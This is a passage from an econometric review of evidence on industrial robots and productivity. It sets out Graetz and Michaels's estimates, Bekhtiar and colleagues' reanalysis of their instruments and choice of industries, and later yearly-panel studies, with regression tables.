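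The fall from 0.57 to 0.35 has two possible explanations. Industries that suit robots may also have had faster technical progress for other reasons, in which case 0.57 is too high. In electronics, for example, output per hour tripled, probably more because of better chips than because of robots. Graetz and Michaels found similar results without electronics, but other industries may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Or 0.35 may be too low. Graetz and Michaels point out that differences in how industries make things may be the reason robots spread in some and not in others. Industry fixed effects discard that variation, and errors in the robot counts make up a larger part of what remains.

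The evidence is weaker when the regressions include both industry fixed effects and capital controls. Bekhtiar and colleagues estimated this version using the data Graetz and Michaels had published and the code they had shared. The coefficient was 0.27 with a standard error of 0.18, so it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In their 2015 paper, Graetz and Michaels had also found a smaller and less precise coefficient with both sets of controls, which they attributed to losing countries that lacked capital data. The later regressions keep 224 of the 238 country-industry pairs, so missing data can explain less of the drop in the coefficient.

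### Costs, prices, wages and jobs

Output per hour can rise without costs falling, so the results for other outcomes also matter. The estimates below come from Bekhtiar and colleagues' re-run, except those for total hours, which come from the later version of their paper and include one more control. Each estimate is the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking, with its standard error in brackets.

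| Outcome | Country fixed effects and controls | Industry fixed effects added |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour (log change) | 0.66 (0.24) | 0.27 (0.18) |
| TFP (log change) | 0.47 (0.19) | 0.16 (0.16) |
| Output prices (log change) | −0.51 (0.21) | −0.22 (0.15) |
| Hourly wages (log change) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Total hours (log change) | −0.18 (0.17) | 0.01 (0.11) |
| Low-skilled share of hours (percentage points) | −5.7 (1.6) | −4.1 (1.6) |

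TFP accounts for about 70 per cent of the gain in output per hour in the first column, compared with about 5 per cent in the invented factory of the first section. If the estimate is right, robots saved far more than a tenth of the cost of the tasks they took over. But TFP's share could also be this large because robot-using industries had faster technical progress from other sources, and the drop to 0.16 with industry fixed effects partly supports this explanation.

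Prices fell almost as much as productivity rose, and wages hardly changed. If the price index is the one used to convert value added into real terms, value added per hour in current money rose by only 0.66 − 0.51 = 0.15, so about three quarters of the gain went to buyers as lower prices. Wages rose by 0.04, which leaves 0.11 for the owners of capital. However, this kind of regression is poorly suited to detecting a wage effect. Industries in one country hire from the same labour market, so the country fixed effect would absorb a wage rise that spread to all of them.

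There is no clear effect on total hours. The 2015 paper has a coefficient of 0.03 with country fixed effects alone, and the re-run has −0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Graetz and Michaels conclude that robots did not significantly reduce total employment but did reduce the share of work done by low-skilled people, roughly those who did not finish secondary school. The fall in the low-skilled share is the only result in the table that remains statistically significant with industry fixed effects. It happened partly because high-skilled work grew, and the evidence that the number of low-skilled hours fell is weaker. From the bottom to the top of the ranking, low-skilled hours fell by 0.13 in logs and high-skilled hours rose by 0.18, both with standard errors of about 0.10.

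### Hours on both sides of the regression

Graetz and Michaels note that their estimates could be biased because hours worked are the denominator of both output per hour and robot density. Suppose an industry has 1,000 robots, 100 million hours of work and the same output in both 1993 and 2007. If statisticians undercount its hours by 10 per cent in 2007, recorded robot density rises from 10 to 11.1 per million hours, and recorded output per hour rises by 11 per cent. It would look as if robots had raised productivity, although neither robot density nor productivity had changed.

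To check whether errors in hours drive the result, Graetz and Michaels use growth in value added as the outcome, so that hours enter only the robot measure. The coefficient is 0.60 with country fixed effects and 0.36 with industry fixed effects added, almost the same as for output per hour. Errors in hours are therefore unlikely to explain much of the result. The check does not address reverse causality, which may affect value added even more than output per hour. Concern about reverse causality and errors in the robot counts led Graetz and Michaels to build two instruments from the kinds of task that robots can do.

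The results changed little when Graetz and Michaels used depreciation rates of 5 or 15 per cent, left out countries whose early robot stocks they had imputed, or dropped one country or one industry at a time. Controlling for each country-industry pair's growth between 1979 and 1993 also made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that robots simply went to industries that had long been growing fast. Limiting the sample to industries that produce tradable goods reduced the estimated effect on output per hour, except in the regressions with industry fixed effects.

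### Diminishing gains

To see whether each extra robot adds as much as the last, Graetz and Michaels divided the country-industry pairs into four groups by their change in robot density and compared the upper three with the lowest. With country fixed effects, log output per hour grew by 0.124 more in the second group than in the lowest, 0.200 more in the third and 0.446 more in the top group. The top group's difference is about 3.2 percentage points a year.

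The increase in robots was far more uneven than these gains. On average, the top group added more than ten times as many robots per hour worked as the third group, which added more than ten times as many as the second. If both ratios were exactly ten and the second group added 1 unit of robots, the third would have added 10 and the top group 100. The gain would then rise by 0.076 for the 9 extra units between the second and third groups, and by 0.246 for the 90 extra units between the third and top groups, which is about a third as much per robot.

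Graetz and Michaels read this pattern as a sign of congestion or diminishing marginal gains, and warn that adding ever more robots is no cure for slow growth. In the task model, gains should diminish because firms automate the tasks with the largest savings first. The main regression also builds in the pattern because it is linear in ranks. Moving up the ranking takes very few robots near the bottom and a great many near the top, so the estimated gain per robot is smaller near the top.

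The start of the curve is hard to take literally, though. Weighted by hours, the median increase was only about 0.02 robots per million hours, or one robot for about 28,000 full-time workers, and pairs in the second group added less than that. So few robots cannot have raised output per hour by 13 per cent (0.124 in logs). The standard error is 0.110, so the estimate may be due to chance. If it isn't, the industries in the second group must have differed from those in the lowest group in some way other than robots, and gains per robot decline less steeply than the estimates imply.

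## Instruments based on robot-suited tasks, and the choice of industries

To deal with reverse causality, Graetz and Michaels needed a factor that made some industries more likely than others to adopt robots, but that productivity growth between 1993 and 2007 could not have influenced. They used the jobs that Americans did in 1980, when few factories had robots.

### Welders, assemblers and painters in 1980

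Graetz and Michaels's main instrument is the share of replaceable hours. They start from the IFR's list of robot applications, such as welding, painting and assembling, and classify an occupation in the 2000 US census as replaceable if its title contains one of them. They then match these occupations to those in the 1980 census and calculate the share of each industry's hours that replaceable occupations supplied. An industry where welders worked 15 of every 100 hours, assemblers 10 and painters 5 would have a share of 0.30. The actual shares range from 0 to about 0.4.

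This rule is crude. It could count a house painter as replaceable along with someone who paints car doors, and it misses jobs that suit robots if their titles lack the right word. These errors weaken the first stage, but they do not bias the estimate as long as they are unrelated to productivity growth.

The other instrument measures how much of an industry's physical work in 1980 consisted of reaching and handling. Industrial robots mostly do these two tasks, so industries with a high value should have had more use for robots later. The values range only from about 0.3 to 0.5.

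Both instruments are based on American jobs as they were thirteen years before the study period begins, so a boom in Spanish food processing in 2000 cannot have changed them. They rely on the assumption that an industry's mix of tasks is much the same in every country, or at least that industries rank in much the same order.

### First stages and 2SLS estimates

The table shows how well each instrument predicts robot adoption and the resulting estimate for output per hour. The figures come from the re-run by Bekhtiar and colleagues, with country fixed effects and the wage and capital controls. As before, robot adoption is a country-industry pair's rank from 0 to 1. Standard errors are in brackets.

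| Instrument | First stage | F-statistic | Ordinary regression | 2SLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable hours | 1.198 (0.187) | 34.4 | 0.646 (0.251) | 1.032 (0.394) |
| Reaching and handling | 2.141 (0.448) | 19.3 | 0.663 (0.236) | 1.020 (0.421) |

An industry whose share of replaceable hours was ten percentage points higher in 1980 stood about 0.12 higher in the ranking of robot adoption. A five-point difference in reaching and handling corresponds to a difference of about 0.11 in the ranking. Both F-statistics are above the usual minimum of 10 when adoption is measured by rank, but the F-statistic for replaceable hours is only 5.2 when adoption is measured by the raw change in robot density.

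The 2SLS estimates are 50 to 60 per cent larger than the OLS estimates. The 2SLS coefficient of 1.03 means that output per hour grew 7.4 percentage points a year faster at the top of the ranking than at the bottom, compared with 4.6 points in the OLS regression. If the main source of bias had been booming industries buying robots, 2SLS should have lowered the estimate.

The increase may come from error in the robot counts, which biases OLS estimates toward zero but not 2SLS estimates. To explain the whole gap, random error would have to make up more than a third of the variation in ranks that remains after the controls (1 − 0.646/1.032 = 0.37). That is possible, given how many robots are unclassified and how many starting stocks are imputed. The gap of 0.39 could also be due to chance, since it is about one standard error. The instruments may also be related to productivity growth for reasons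 that do not involve robots.

Even a modest link of that kind would matter. Suppose productivity would have grown 0.36 percentage points a year faster, even without robots, in industries where the share of replaceable hours is ten points higher, because computer-controlled machine tools, which the IFR does not count, suit the same sort of work. Over fourteen years this adds 0.05 to log output per hour. Since the same ten points predict a rise of 0.12 in the robot ranking, the 2SLS estimate would be too high by about 0.42. An estimate of 1.03 would then imply a true effect of about 0.61, slightly less than the ordinary regression gives.

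### Industries without robots, and the years before 1993

Graetz and Michaels tested whether the instruments were related to productivity growth for reasons other than robots. They checked whether the instruments predicted growth in country-industry pairs that had no robots, and whether they predicted growth between 1979 and 1993, before most of the robots arrived. They found no significant relationship in either case.

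These results support the instruments, but neither check is very sensitive. The pairs without robots are a minority of the sample and are probably concentrated outside manufacturing, where few hours are replaceable. With so few pairs and so little variation in the instrument, a regression could easily miss a link of a few tenths of a point a year.

Transport equipment makers already had about 40 per cent of their 2007 robot density in 1993. If robots raise output per hour as much as the 2SLS estimates imply, replaceable hours should therefore have predicted some growth before 1993 as well. Finding none eases the concern about other causes but casts slight doubt on the size of the estimated effect, unless early robots had much smaller effects than later ones.

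The check also misses causes that began only after 1993. Import competition from China and eastern Europe is an obvious one, since it grew quickly in these years and affected factories far more than schools or building sites. Bekhtiar and colleagues tested it by adding the initial level and the change of each industry's net imports from those countries. The 2SLS estimate rose only from 1.032 to 1.046.

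### No room for industry fixed effects

Graetz and Michaels calculated each industry's replaceable share once, from American data, so it is the same in every country. Industry fixed effects would therefore absorb all the variation in the instrument, leaving none for the first stage. The re-run has 224 observations, but the instrument takes only 14 different values.

This rules out the control that changed the earlier results most. The regression with industry fixed effects, which gives 0.251 in the same re-run, uses differences between countries within an industry, while 2SLS uses only differences between industries. The ordinary regression uses both, so its result lies between theirs.

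If the instrument were valid and the robot counts accurate, the two comparisons should give similar estimates, but they give 0.25 and 1.03. Measurement error could explain some of the gap. The rest would have to come from robots having a larger effect in industries whose tasks suit them, or from other reasons those industries grew faster. The only protection against those other reasons is to control for wages, capital, ICT and any other relevant factors a researcher can find in the data.

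Later researchers have accepted the same limitation. In *The rise of robots and the fall of routine jobs*, de Vries, Gentile and colleagues (2020) used the share of an industry's tasks that robots can do as an instrument, with data on 19 industries in 37 countries from 2005 to 2015. They studied jobs rather than productivity, and found that robots lowered the share of routine manual work in rich countries but not in emerging economies. Their regressions also include country fixed effects and rely on differences between industries. Bekhtiar and colleagues say their warnings apply to this study and to one on the gender pay gap in Europe.

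### Ten industries instead of fourteen

Researchers who cannot remove the differences between industries can instead compare industries that differ less. Bekhtiar and colleagues kept the nine manufacturing industries and mining, and dropped agriculture, construction, utilities, and education and research. They point out that dropping every industry that still had fewer than one robot per ten million hours in 2007 would give the same sample.

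They also added controls, including net imports and the initial shares of workers aged 30 to 49 and over 50. They included the age shares because ageing may both encourage firms to buy robots and affect productivity directly. The age data are missing for Denmark, France, Ireland and Sweden, so regressions with all the controls cover 12 countries instead of 16.

| Effect on log output per hour | All 14 industries | Manufacturing and mining |
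|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, original controls | 0.646 (0.251) | 0.166 (0.198) |
| Industry fixed effects, original controls | 0.251 (0.172) | 0.262 (0.231) |
| 2SLS, original controls | 1.032 (0.394) | 0.516 (0.321) |
| Ordinary regression, all controls | 0.657 (0.242) | 0.325 (0.202) |
| Industry fixed effects, all controls | 0.332 (0.226) | 0.490 (0.361) |
| 2SLS, all controls | 1.207 (0.312) | 0.614 (0.294) |

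With the original controls, the ordinary estimate falls by three quarters and the 2SLS estimate by half. The estimate with industry fixed effects hardly changes, which makes sense because it did not rely on comparing factories with schools. The ordinary estimate is also much closer to the fixed-effects estimate in the smaller sample. Bekhtiar and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining ten industries have fewer hidden differences.

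The 2SLS estimate in the smaller sample is statistically significant only with the age controls. Within the same 12 countries, adding these controls changes the estimate from 0.518 (standard error 0.321) to 0.568 (standard error 0.269), so the loss of four countries does not explain the difference in significance. The final estimate, 0.614, is 2.1 times its standard error, which is just enough by the usual standard. But the standard errors are clustered on only ten industries, and a stricter test that is often recommended would require a ratio of about 2.3.

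The results do not depend on ranking the changes in robot density. In the smaller sample, the 2SLS estimate falls from 0.173 to 0.068 with the raw change and from 0.934 to 0.565 with the logarithm of one plus density. However, the first stage in that sample is weak with both measures, with F-statistics of 3.3 and 5.8, compared with 30.5 for ranks.

### Why industries with hardly any robots matter so much

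The four dropped industries added almost no robots but account for more than half of the hours in the sample. The first version of the reanalysis by Bekhtiar and colleagues showed that, in a plot of robot adoption against replaceable hours, these industries form a separate cluster from the rest. A line fitted through both clusters mostly reflects the distance between them.

A rough calculation shows how far this goes. The previous section listed the growth and approximate weights of ten industries, six in manufacturing and the four that Bekhtiar and colleagues dropped. The weighted average change in log output per hour is about 0.54 for the six and 0.16 for the four. Their average positions in the robot ranking are about 0.75 and 0.36. Dividing the difference in growth by the difference in rank gives

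(0.54 − 0.16) / (0.75 − 0.36) = 0.97

This is close to the 2SLS estimate of 1.03, although the calculation uses only whether each industry is in manufacturing and no information about welding, assembling or any other task. Without electronics, the result falls to about 0.7.

For the full sample, the instrument's validity therefore depends largely on whether factories would have grown as slowly as construction and education if they had not bought robots. Bekhtiar and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would have. Factories and mines compete on price in world markets, while farms and utilities are heavily regulated and subsidized, schools mainly serve their own country, and research competes more on quality than on cost. Statisticians also often measure the output of public schools by their inputs, which keeps measured productivity nearly flat regardless of how teaching changes.

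Within manufacturing, the link between adding robots and growth in output per hour is much looser. Output per hour grew faster in paper, which added few robots, than in food or metal, which added many more. Chemicals and transport equipment fit the expected pattern better. With only ten industries, one or two exceptions can change the slope a great deal.

The ordinary estimate for the smaller sample is itself sensitive to the choice of industries and controls. For the nine manufacturing industries alone, with exactly the controls that Graetz and Michaels used, it is 0.024. Adding mining raises it to 0.086, and controlling for the initial share of ICT in capital raises it to 0.166. Bekhtiar and colleagues have softened their conclusions accordingly. In their first version, from February 2021, they described the effects as collapsing in the industries that adopted robots. By December they reported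 instead that the labour-productivity effect halved, and in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they wrote that the choice of industries only partly drives the original results.

### TFP, prices, wages and hours

The table gives the 2SLS estimates for the other outcomes, again as the difference in log change between the top and bottom of the ranking.

| Outcome | All 14 industries, original controls | Manufacturing and mining, original controls | All 14 industries, all controls | Manufacturing and mining, all controls |
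|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.762 (0.334) | 0.651 (0.251) | 0.905 (0.217) | 0.716 (0.230) |
| Output prices | −0.728 (0.356) | −0.415 (0.336) | −0.879 (0.289) | −0.496 (0.298) |
| Hourly wages | 0.084 (0.026) | −0.021 (0.018) | 0.049 (0.037) | −0.054 (0.011) |
| Hours worked | −0.472 (0.316) | 0.717 (0.348) | −0.682 (0.317) | 0.617 (0.356) |

The TFP estimates hold up better than those for output per hour. The 2SLS estimate falls by only 15 to 20 per cent and remains significant in every version, although the OLS estimate drops from 0.444 to 0.105. The 2SLS result is the best evidence in the reanalysis that robots lowered costs and did more than replace labour with capital. In the smaller sample, however, the TFP gain is larger than the gain in output per hour (0.716 against 0.614), whereas robots that replace workers should raise output per hour by more than TFP. The difference is well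 within the standard errors, and the TFP regressions have one country fewer, but it suggests that neither number is accurate to within a tenth or two.

The fall in prices also shrinks by almost half and is no longer statistically significant. If firms cut their prices by less than their costs, their owners keep some of the gain as higher profit margins.

In the full sample, robots appear to raise wages by about 8 per cent from the bottom of the ranking to the top. But in manufacturing and mining, with all the controls, they appear to lower wages by about 5 per cent, or 0.4 per cent a year. Bekhtiar and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to workers with mid-level education, and note that it agrees with the lower wages Acemoglu and Restrepo found in American regions. The evidence for a fall is weaker than the small standard error of 0.011 suggests, because the ordinary and fixed-effect estimates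 for the same sample are −0.016 and −0.020, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

The estimated relationship between robots and hours worked also changes sign when the regression covers only manufacturing and mining. Between 1993 and 2007, hours fell by about 16 per cent on average in these industries and rose by about 2 per cent in the other four, so a regression on all of them links robots to the decline of manufacturing employment, which had many causes. Within manufacturing and mining, industries that added more robots lost fewer hours. The coefficient falls from 0.617 to 0.055 when the regression controls for changes in output and prices, which is consistent with industries with more robots keeping their workers because they sold more.

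The original study's most robust result about jobs, a fall in the share of work done by low-skilled people, does not hold when the sample is limited to manufacturing and mining. With all controls, the 2SLS estimate is −13.7 percentage points for the full sample and −0.5 for the smaller one, with a standard error of 0.6. Some other estimates for the smaller sample show the middle-skilled share falling instead, by 1.6 points in the ordinary regression and 2.6 with industry fixed effects, but the 2SLS estimate for that share is close to zero.

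### Monotonicity and the reaching-and-handling instrument

If robots help some industries more than others, 2SLS also requires monotonicity. This means the instrument must push robot adoption in the same direction everywhere, though it can have no effect in some places.

Suppose there are two equal groups of industries. A higher value of the instrument leads the first group to add two more robots per thousand workers than it otherwise would, and the second group to add one fewer. Each robot per thousand workers raises output per hour by 1 per cent in the first group and 3 per cent in the second, so growth rises by 2 percentage points in the first group and falls by 3 in the second. On average, adoption rises by half a robot per thousand workers and growth falls by half a percentage point. The 2SLS estimate is therefore that one more robot per thousand workers lowers productivity by 1 per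 cent, even though robots raise productivity in both groups. If the effect were 1 per cent in both groups, the estimate would be correct.

The condition matters when some industries gain more than others from a technology and those that gain most adopt it most. Bekhtiar and colleagues argue that both are true of robots. Carmakers presumably bought so many robots because they gained more from them than paper mills did.

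The reaching-and-handling instrument appears to fail this condition.

| Industries | First stage | F-statistic | 2SLS effect on log output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 2.141 (0.448) | 19.3 | 1.020 (0.421) |
| Nine manufacturing industries | −4.466 (1.604) | 5.9 | −0.990 (0.851) |
| Manufacturing and mining | −1.793 (2.197) | 0.5 | −1.665 (2.253) |

Across all industries, those that did more reaching and handling in 1980 tended to have more robots later, but within manufacturing they tended to have fewer. The relationship is positive in the full sample because manufacturing industries as a group do more of this work than other industries and also have more robots. Clothing may partly explain the negative relationship within manufacturing. Sewing involves a lot of reaching and handling, but de Vries and colleagues note that it needs dexterity that is hard to program.

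The estimated effect of robots changes sign as a result. Within manufacturing, industries with more reaching and handling had faster growth in output per hour, with a coefficient of 4.424. Dividing this by the first-stage coefficient of −4.466 gives −0.99, so robots seem to reduce productivity. But these industries also added fewer robots, so unless the pattern is a coincidence, something other than robots connects reaching and handling to productivity growth. That is a problem for the instrument in the full sample too, even if robots have the same effect in every industry.

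A test of first-stage strength would not always reveal that the first stage has the wrong sign. When Bekhtiar and colleagues add the age controls in the manufacturing sample, the F-statistic rises to 10.6, above the usual threshold, but the first stage is still negative. The sign is also reversed in their data for 2010 to 2015.

The negative slope across nine industries is not conclusive evidence that monotonicity fails, because monotonicity concerns what a single industry would have done if its tasks had been different, which nobody can observe. The slope could also come from some other feature of the industries with a lot of reaching and handling, such as small firms or low wages. In either case, the instrument is a poor guide within manufacturing.

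Replaceable hours do not have this problem. The first-stage coefficient is positive in both samples and about twice as large in manufacturing and mining (2.366) as in the other sample (1.198). Bekhtiar and colleagues use this instrument for all their main estimates.

### The case for the original estimate

The reanalysis weakens the best-known result, a growth contribution of 0.36 percentage points a year, less than the halving of the 2SLS coefficients might imply, because that result comes from the ordinary regression with industry fixed effects, which doesn't use the instruments. When Bekhtiar and colleagues ran that kind of regression on manufacturing and mining alone, they got a coefficient of 0.374, close to the original 0.35. Their estimate of the growth contribution is lower, at about 0.25 percentage points a year, but the coefficient does not explain the difference.

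Graetz and Michaels also found part of the pattern when they checked industries that produce tradable goods. The reanalysis finds the same thing with a slightly different selection of industries, and adds the corresponding results for the instruments, wages and hours.

Dropping industries also leaves smaller differences in robot adoption, so errors in the robot counts make up more of those differences, and an ordinary regression will underestimate the effect. This could explain part of the fall from 0.646 to 0.166, and it may be why the 2SLS estimate, which corrects for random errors, fell by less. The standard errors are also large. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2SLS estimate of 0.516 runs from about −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero and the full-sample estimate of 1.03.

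Keeping construction and education in the sample can also be defended in principle. In most studies of cause and effect, untreated cases are the natural comparison group, and these industries are close to untreated. Removing them leaves only industries that adopted robots to different degrees. Bekhtiar and colleagues object that a comparison group is useful only if it would otherwise have grown at a similar rate, and there is little reason to expect that of building firms and car plants. The evidence favours them on this point. The full-sample 2SLS estimate is four times the one with industry fixed effects, and a crude comparison of factories with everything else nearly reproduces the full-sample estimate.

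Graetz and Michaels do not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis. The replication atlas of FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists the paper by Bekhtiar and colleagues as the only reproduction of *Robots at Work* and records its outcome as mixed. FORRT based that rating on the abstract and did not check the calculations.

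## Year-by-year panels and the period after 2007

Every estimate in the last two sections uses a single change for each country-industry pair, measured from 1993 to 2007. Other economists have used yearly panels, with one observation per pair per year. These panels have many more observations, can show whether robots arrive before or after productivity rises, and allow a fixed effect for each pair. Newer data also extend past 2007, so researchers can check whether the effect lasted.

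### One year, three years or fourteen

Errors in the robot counts bias estimates more in yearly data than over longer periods. The error in a recorded change comes only from the counts in its first and last years, so it is no larger over fourteen years than over one, while real differences between industries build up. If some industries always add robots faster than others, and errors make up half of the variation in one-year changes, a regression on one-year changes gives half the true effect. Over three years the real variation is nine times as large, so the estimate is 10 per cent too low. Over fourteen years it is less than 1 per cent too low.

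Regressions on yearly data also understate effects that take time to appear. For example, a robot might raise output per hour by 1 per cent in total, with a third of the gain in the year of purchase and a third in each of the next two years, as the factory reorganises its line. If robot purchases are uncorrelated from year to year, a regression of this year's growth on this year's robots captures only a third of the effect, while a fourteen-year change captures more than 90 per cent. Researchers with yearly data can deal with this by including robot growth in earlier years (lags) and adding up the coefficients.

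The business cycle can bias yearly estimates upward. In a recession, firms keep more staff than they need, so output per hour falls, and they put off buying robots. Productivity and robot purchases then recover together, which looks like an effect of robots in the regression. A fixed effect for each country in each year removes the effects of a recession that all of a country's industries share, but not the extra damage to carmakers. In a long difference, a temporary slump matters only if it falls in the first or last year.

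A long gap has a drawback too, because it leaves more time for unmeasured shocks to affect both robots and productivity, as Kromann, Malchow-Møller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Automation and Productivity*. They tried both approaches on a short period.

### TFP in nine countries, 2004–2007

Kromann and her co-authors used data on ten manufacturing industries in nine countries, including Germany and Japan, for the four years from 2004 to 2007. They estimated a production function, an equation that relates an industry's output to its inputs:

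log value added = α × log ICT capital + β × log other capital + γ × log hours + δ × robot intensity + fixed effects + error

Robot intensity is the number of robots per million euros of non-ICT capital, divided by the highest value in the sample so it runs from 0 to 1. The equation holds capital and hours constant, so δ measures whether a capital stock with more robots produces more than one of the same size with fewer. For this reason, δ is treated as an effect on TFP. Leaving hours out of the robot measure avoids having them on both sides of the regression.

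The ordinary regression gives a δ of 0.44. The average industry has a robot intensity of 0.066, so its TFP is about 2.9 per cent higher than it would be without robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot intensity (0.15) is associated with 6.6 per cent higher TFP, or 8.9 per cent when the regression includes country-industry fixed effects. Controlling for the share of skilled workers lowers the 8.9 per cent to 7.8 per cent.

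The larger percentages are for an unusually big change in robot intensity. An increase of 0.15 would more than triple the average industry's robot intensity, whereas the total number of robots in the nine countries rose by only about 6 per cent over the period. The estimates with pair fixed effects use only these small changes. They also measure the contribution of capital badly, since the coefficients on both kinds of capital shrink and lose statistical significance. Some of the effect of other machines may therefore be counted as an effect of robots.

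Changes in robot quality affect the estimates less over this short period. The IFR's quality index rose by an average of 6.2 per cent a year from 1990 to 2005. If robots improved at that rate, the coefficient from the regression on three-year changes would fall only from 0.565 to 0.517.

To address reverse causality, Kromann and colleagues used earlier changes in robot intensity as an instrument for its current level. Unlike the share of replaceable hours, this instrument varies over time, so it can be combined with fixed effects. But it is valid only if past robot purchases are unrelated to current productivity shocks. Their test showed that shocks persisted from year to year in the version estimated in levels, so a boom in 2003 could explain both the robots bought then and high output in 2005. Versions estimated in changes also give positive and significant estimates. Kromann and colleagues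 call the support for a causal effect relatively strong, which seems generous because the data cover only four years in the middle of an economic upswing.

They also found higher average wages where robot intensity rose, and no change in labour's share of value added. In the task model, automation should lower that share, though three years may be too short to see a decline.

### Value added along supply chains, 2000–2014

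A robot in a steel mill may benefit the carmaker that buys the steel. Ghodsi, Reiter and colleagues (2020), in *Robotisation, Employment and Industrial Growth Intertwined Across Global Value Chains*, tried to measure such effects with yearly data for advanced and emerging economies. They regressed growth in value added, and separately growth in hours, on growth in the robot stock in the same year and the previous three. The regressions also included robot growth among each industry's suppliers and customers, at home and abroad, and measures of TFP growth. Fixed effects for each country-year and each industry absorb national recessions and worldwide industry trends.

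The coefficients on an industry's own robots add up to 0.023 for real value added and 0.010 for hours. Output per hour grows by the difference between the two growth rates, so the effect on it is about 0.013. A 10 per cent larger robot stock would be associated with output per hour about 0.12 per cent higher. Because the regression uses percentage growth, going from 10 robots to 11 counts the same as going from 1,000 to 1,100, so by construction the gain from each added robot shrinks as the stock grows.

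Ghodsi and colleagues calculate that an industry's own robots added 0.17 percentage points a year to the growth of world value added. Scaling this by 0.013/0.023 gives about 0.1 points for growth in output per hour. Including supply-chain effects raises the figure for value added to 0.78 points, but this larger estimate is not robust. It depends on robots bought by an industry's foreign customers, which contribute 0.83 points, while robots bought by its domestic customers subtract 0.30. When Ghodsi and colleagues leave out the TFP variables, the coefficient for foreign customers falls from 0.100 to 0.024 and is no longer significant. Applying the coefficients from that version to the same robot growth gives a total slightly below zero. The direct coefficient barely changes, from 0.023 to 0.022.

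The direct estimate is still a correlation, because there is no instrument for robot growth. Value added and hours both rise with robots, which would also happen if expanding industries bought more robots. Ghodsi and his co-authors suggest that firms introduce robots when they become more profitable.

### Whole countries as observations

A country-level panel captures effects that industry data miss, but makes the effect of robots harder to detect. If manufacturing produces 15 per cent of a country's output, a 1 per cent productivity gain in its factories raises national productivity by 0.15 per cent, which is hard to separate from the effects of recessions, oil price changes and reforms. Country-level data also don't allow comparisons between industries within a country, which protected the earlier estimates from national shocks.

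In *Improving effects of industrial robot adoption on employment, TFP, and real wage*, Matsuki (2024) studied 52 countries, including China, India and Japan, from 2007 to 2017. He regressed yearly TFP growth on the growth of robots per thousand employees and the square of that growth. In the ordinary regression, the coefficient on robot growth is 0.032, so 10 per cent robot growth is associated with TFP growth about 0.3 points higher. With 2SLS, the coefficient is 0.681, and the same robot growth is associated with TFP growth more than 6 points higher.

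The larger number cannot be right, because it implies that robot growth of 6.3 per cent a year, the sample's overall rate, adds 4 percentage points to annual TFP growth, and that a country whose robot density stayed constant would lose almost 7 per cent of its TFP every year.

The reason is Matsuki's instrument, the yearly growth of research spending on robots by three Japanese makers, Kawasaki, Fanuc and Yaskawa. It is the same for all 52 countries, so it takes only eleven values, one for each year, across the panel's 572 observations. It can therefore pick up anything that affected the whole world in a given year. The financial crisis probably cut research budgets, robot orders and TFP at once, and the 2SLS regressions do not control for it. Year fixed effects would remove such shocks but would also absorb the instrument. Adding controls for the crisis years and for Asian countries to the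 ordinary regression lowers its coefficient to 0.020, with TFP growth 2.8 points lower in 2008 and 2009 than in other years.

The table puts these results in the same units. For comparison, Graetz and Michaels's estimated growth contribution adds up to about 5 per cent over fourteen years, while average robot density across their industries rose to about two and a half times its starting level. Spread evenly over that proportional increase, the gain is about 0.5 per cent for each 10 per cent more robots.

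| Data | Outcome | Effect of 10% more robots |
|---|---|---|
| 17 countries, 1993–2007, long difference | Output per hour | 0.5% |
| Manufacturing in 9 countries, 2004–2007, ordinary regression | TFP | 0.3% |
| Same, with country-industry fixed effects | TFP | 0.4% |
| Industries worldwide, 2000–2014, own robots only | Output per hour | 0.1% |
| 52 countries, 2007–2017, ordinary regression | TFP | 0.3% |
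| Same, 2SLS | TFP | 6.2% |

All the yearly estimates except the one in the last row are smaller than the long-difference estimate. Errors in the yearly robot counts would produce this pattern, as would effects that take time to appear. Using TFP as the outcome would too, because robots that replace workers should raise TFP by less than they raise output per hour. The conversion is rough because the studies cover different industries and the effect of 10 per cent more robots depends on how many robots an industry already has.

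### A smaller effect after 2008

*Robots at work: recent evidence with new data* (Almeida and Sequeira, 2022) returned to long differences and applied the method of Graetz and Michaels to two periods, 1997–2007 and 2008–2017. It covers 14 countries, 11 of them from the original study, and 13 industries similar to those in the original. It kept the ranking by change in robot density, the 10 per cent depreciation rate and the replaceable-hours instrument, but did not control for wages or capital. The table shows the difference in log change between the top and bottom of the ranking, with country fixed effects and standard errors in brackets.

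| Outcome and method | 1997–2007 | 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, ordinary regression | 0.505 (0.106) | 0.156 (0.079) |
| Output per hour, 2SLS | 0.624 (0.105) | 0.229 (0.088) |
| Value added, ordinary regression | 0.434 (0.098) | 0.153 (0.082) |
| Value added, 2SLS | 0.412 (0.093) | 0.094 (0.083) |
| Hours worked, ordinary regression | −0.071 (0.082) | −0.002 (0.045) |
| Hours worked, 2SLS | −0.212 (0.104) | −0.136 (0.063) |
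| Country-industry pairs | 173 | 134 |

The gap in growth between the top and bottom of the ranking shrank from about 5.1 percentage points a year to 1.7 in the ordinary regression, and from 6.2 to 2.5 with 2SLS. Almeida and Sequeira report slightly lower figures for the later period because they divide by ten years, although 2008 to 2017 spans nine. Excluding the hours of the self-employed gives larger estimates, which also fall, by about half.

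The standard errors are probably too small because they do not allow for correlated errors within a country or an industry. In the study by Graetz and Michaels, standard errors were about twice as large in the regressions that allowed for this correlation. Doubling them here would make both estimates for 2008–2017 statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall between the two periods would then be only about 1.3 to 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could account for it.

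Almeida and Sequeira conclude that robots increasingly replaced labour without adding much output. In the 2SLS estimates, value added accounts for 66 per cent of the gain in output per hour in the first period and 41 per cent in the second. But the fall in hours also became smaller, from −0.212 to −0.136, and its share of the gain rose only because the effect on value added shrank faster. In the ordinary regression, by contrast, almost all of the gain for 2008–2017 comes from value added.

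### Slow-growing and fast-growing industries

A quantile regression estimates how robots change growth at a chosen point of the distribution, whereas an ordinary regression estimates how they change average growth. At the 10th percentile, for example, only a tenth of industries grow more slowly after allowing for the control variables. Almeida and Sequeira estimated the effect at nine such points, using the instrument and country fixed effects.

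| Point in the distribution of growth | 1997–2007 | 2008–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.583 (0.154) | 0.385 (0.111) |
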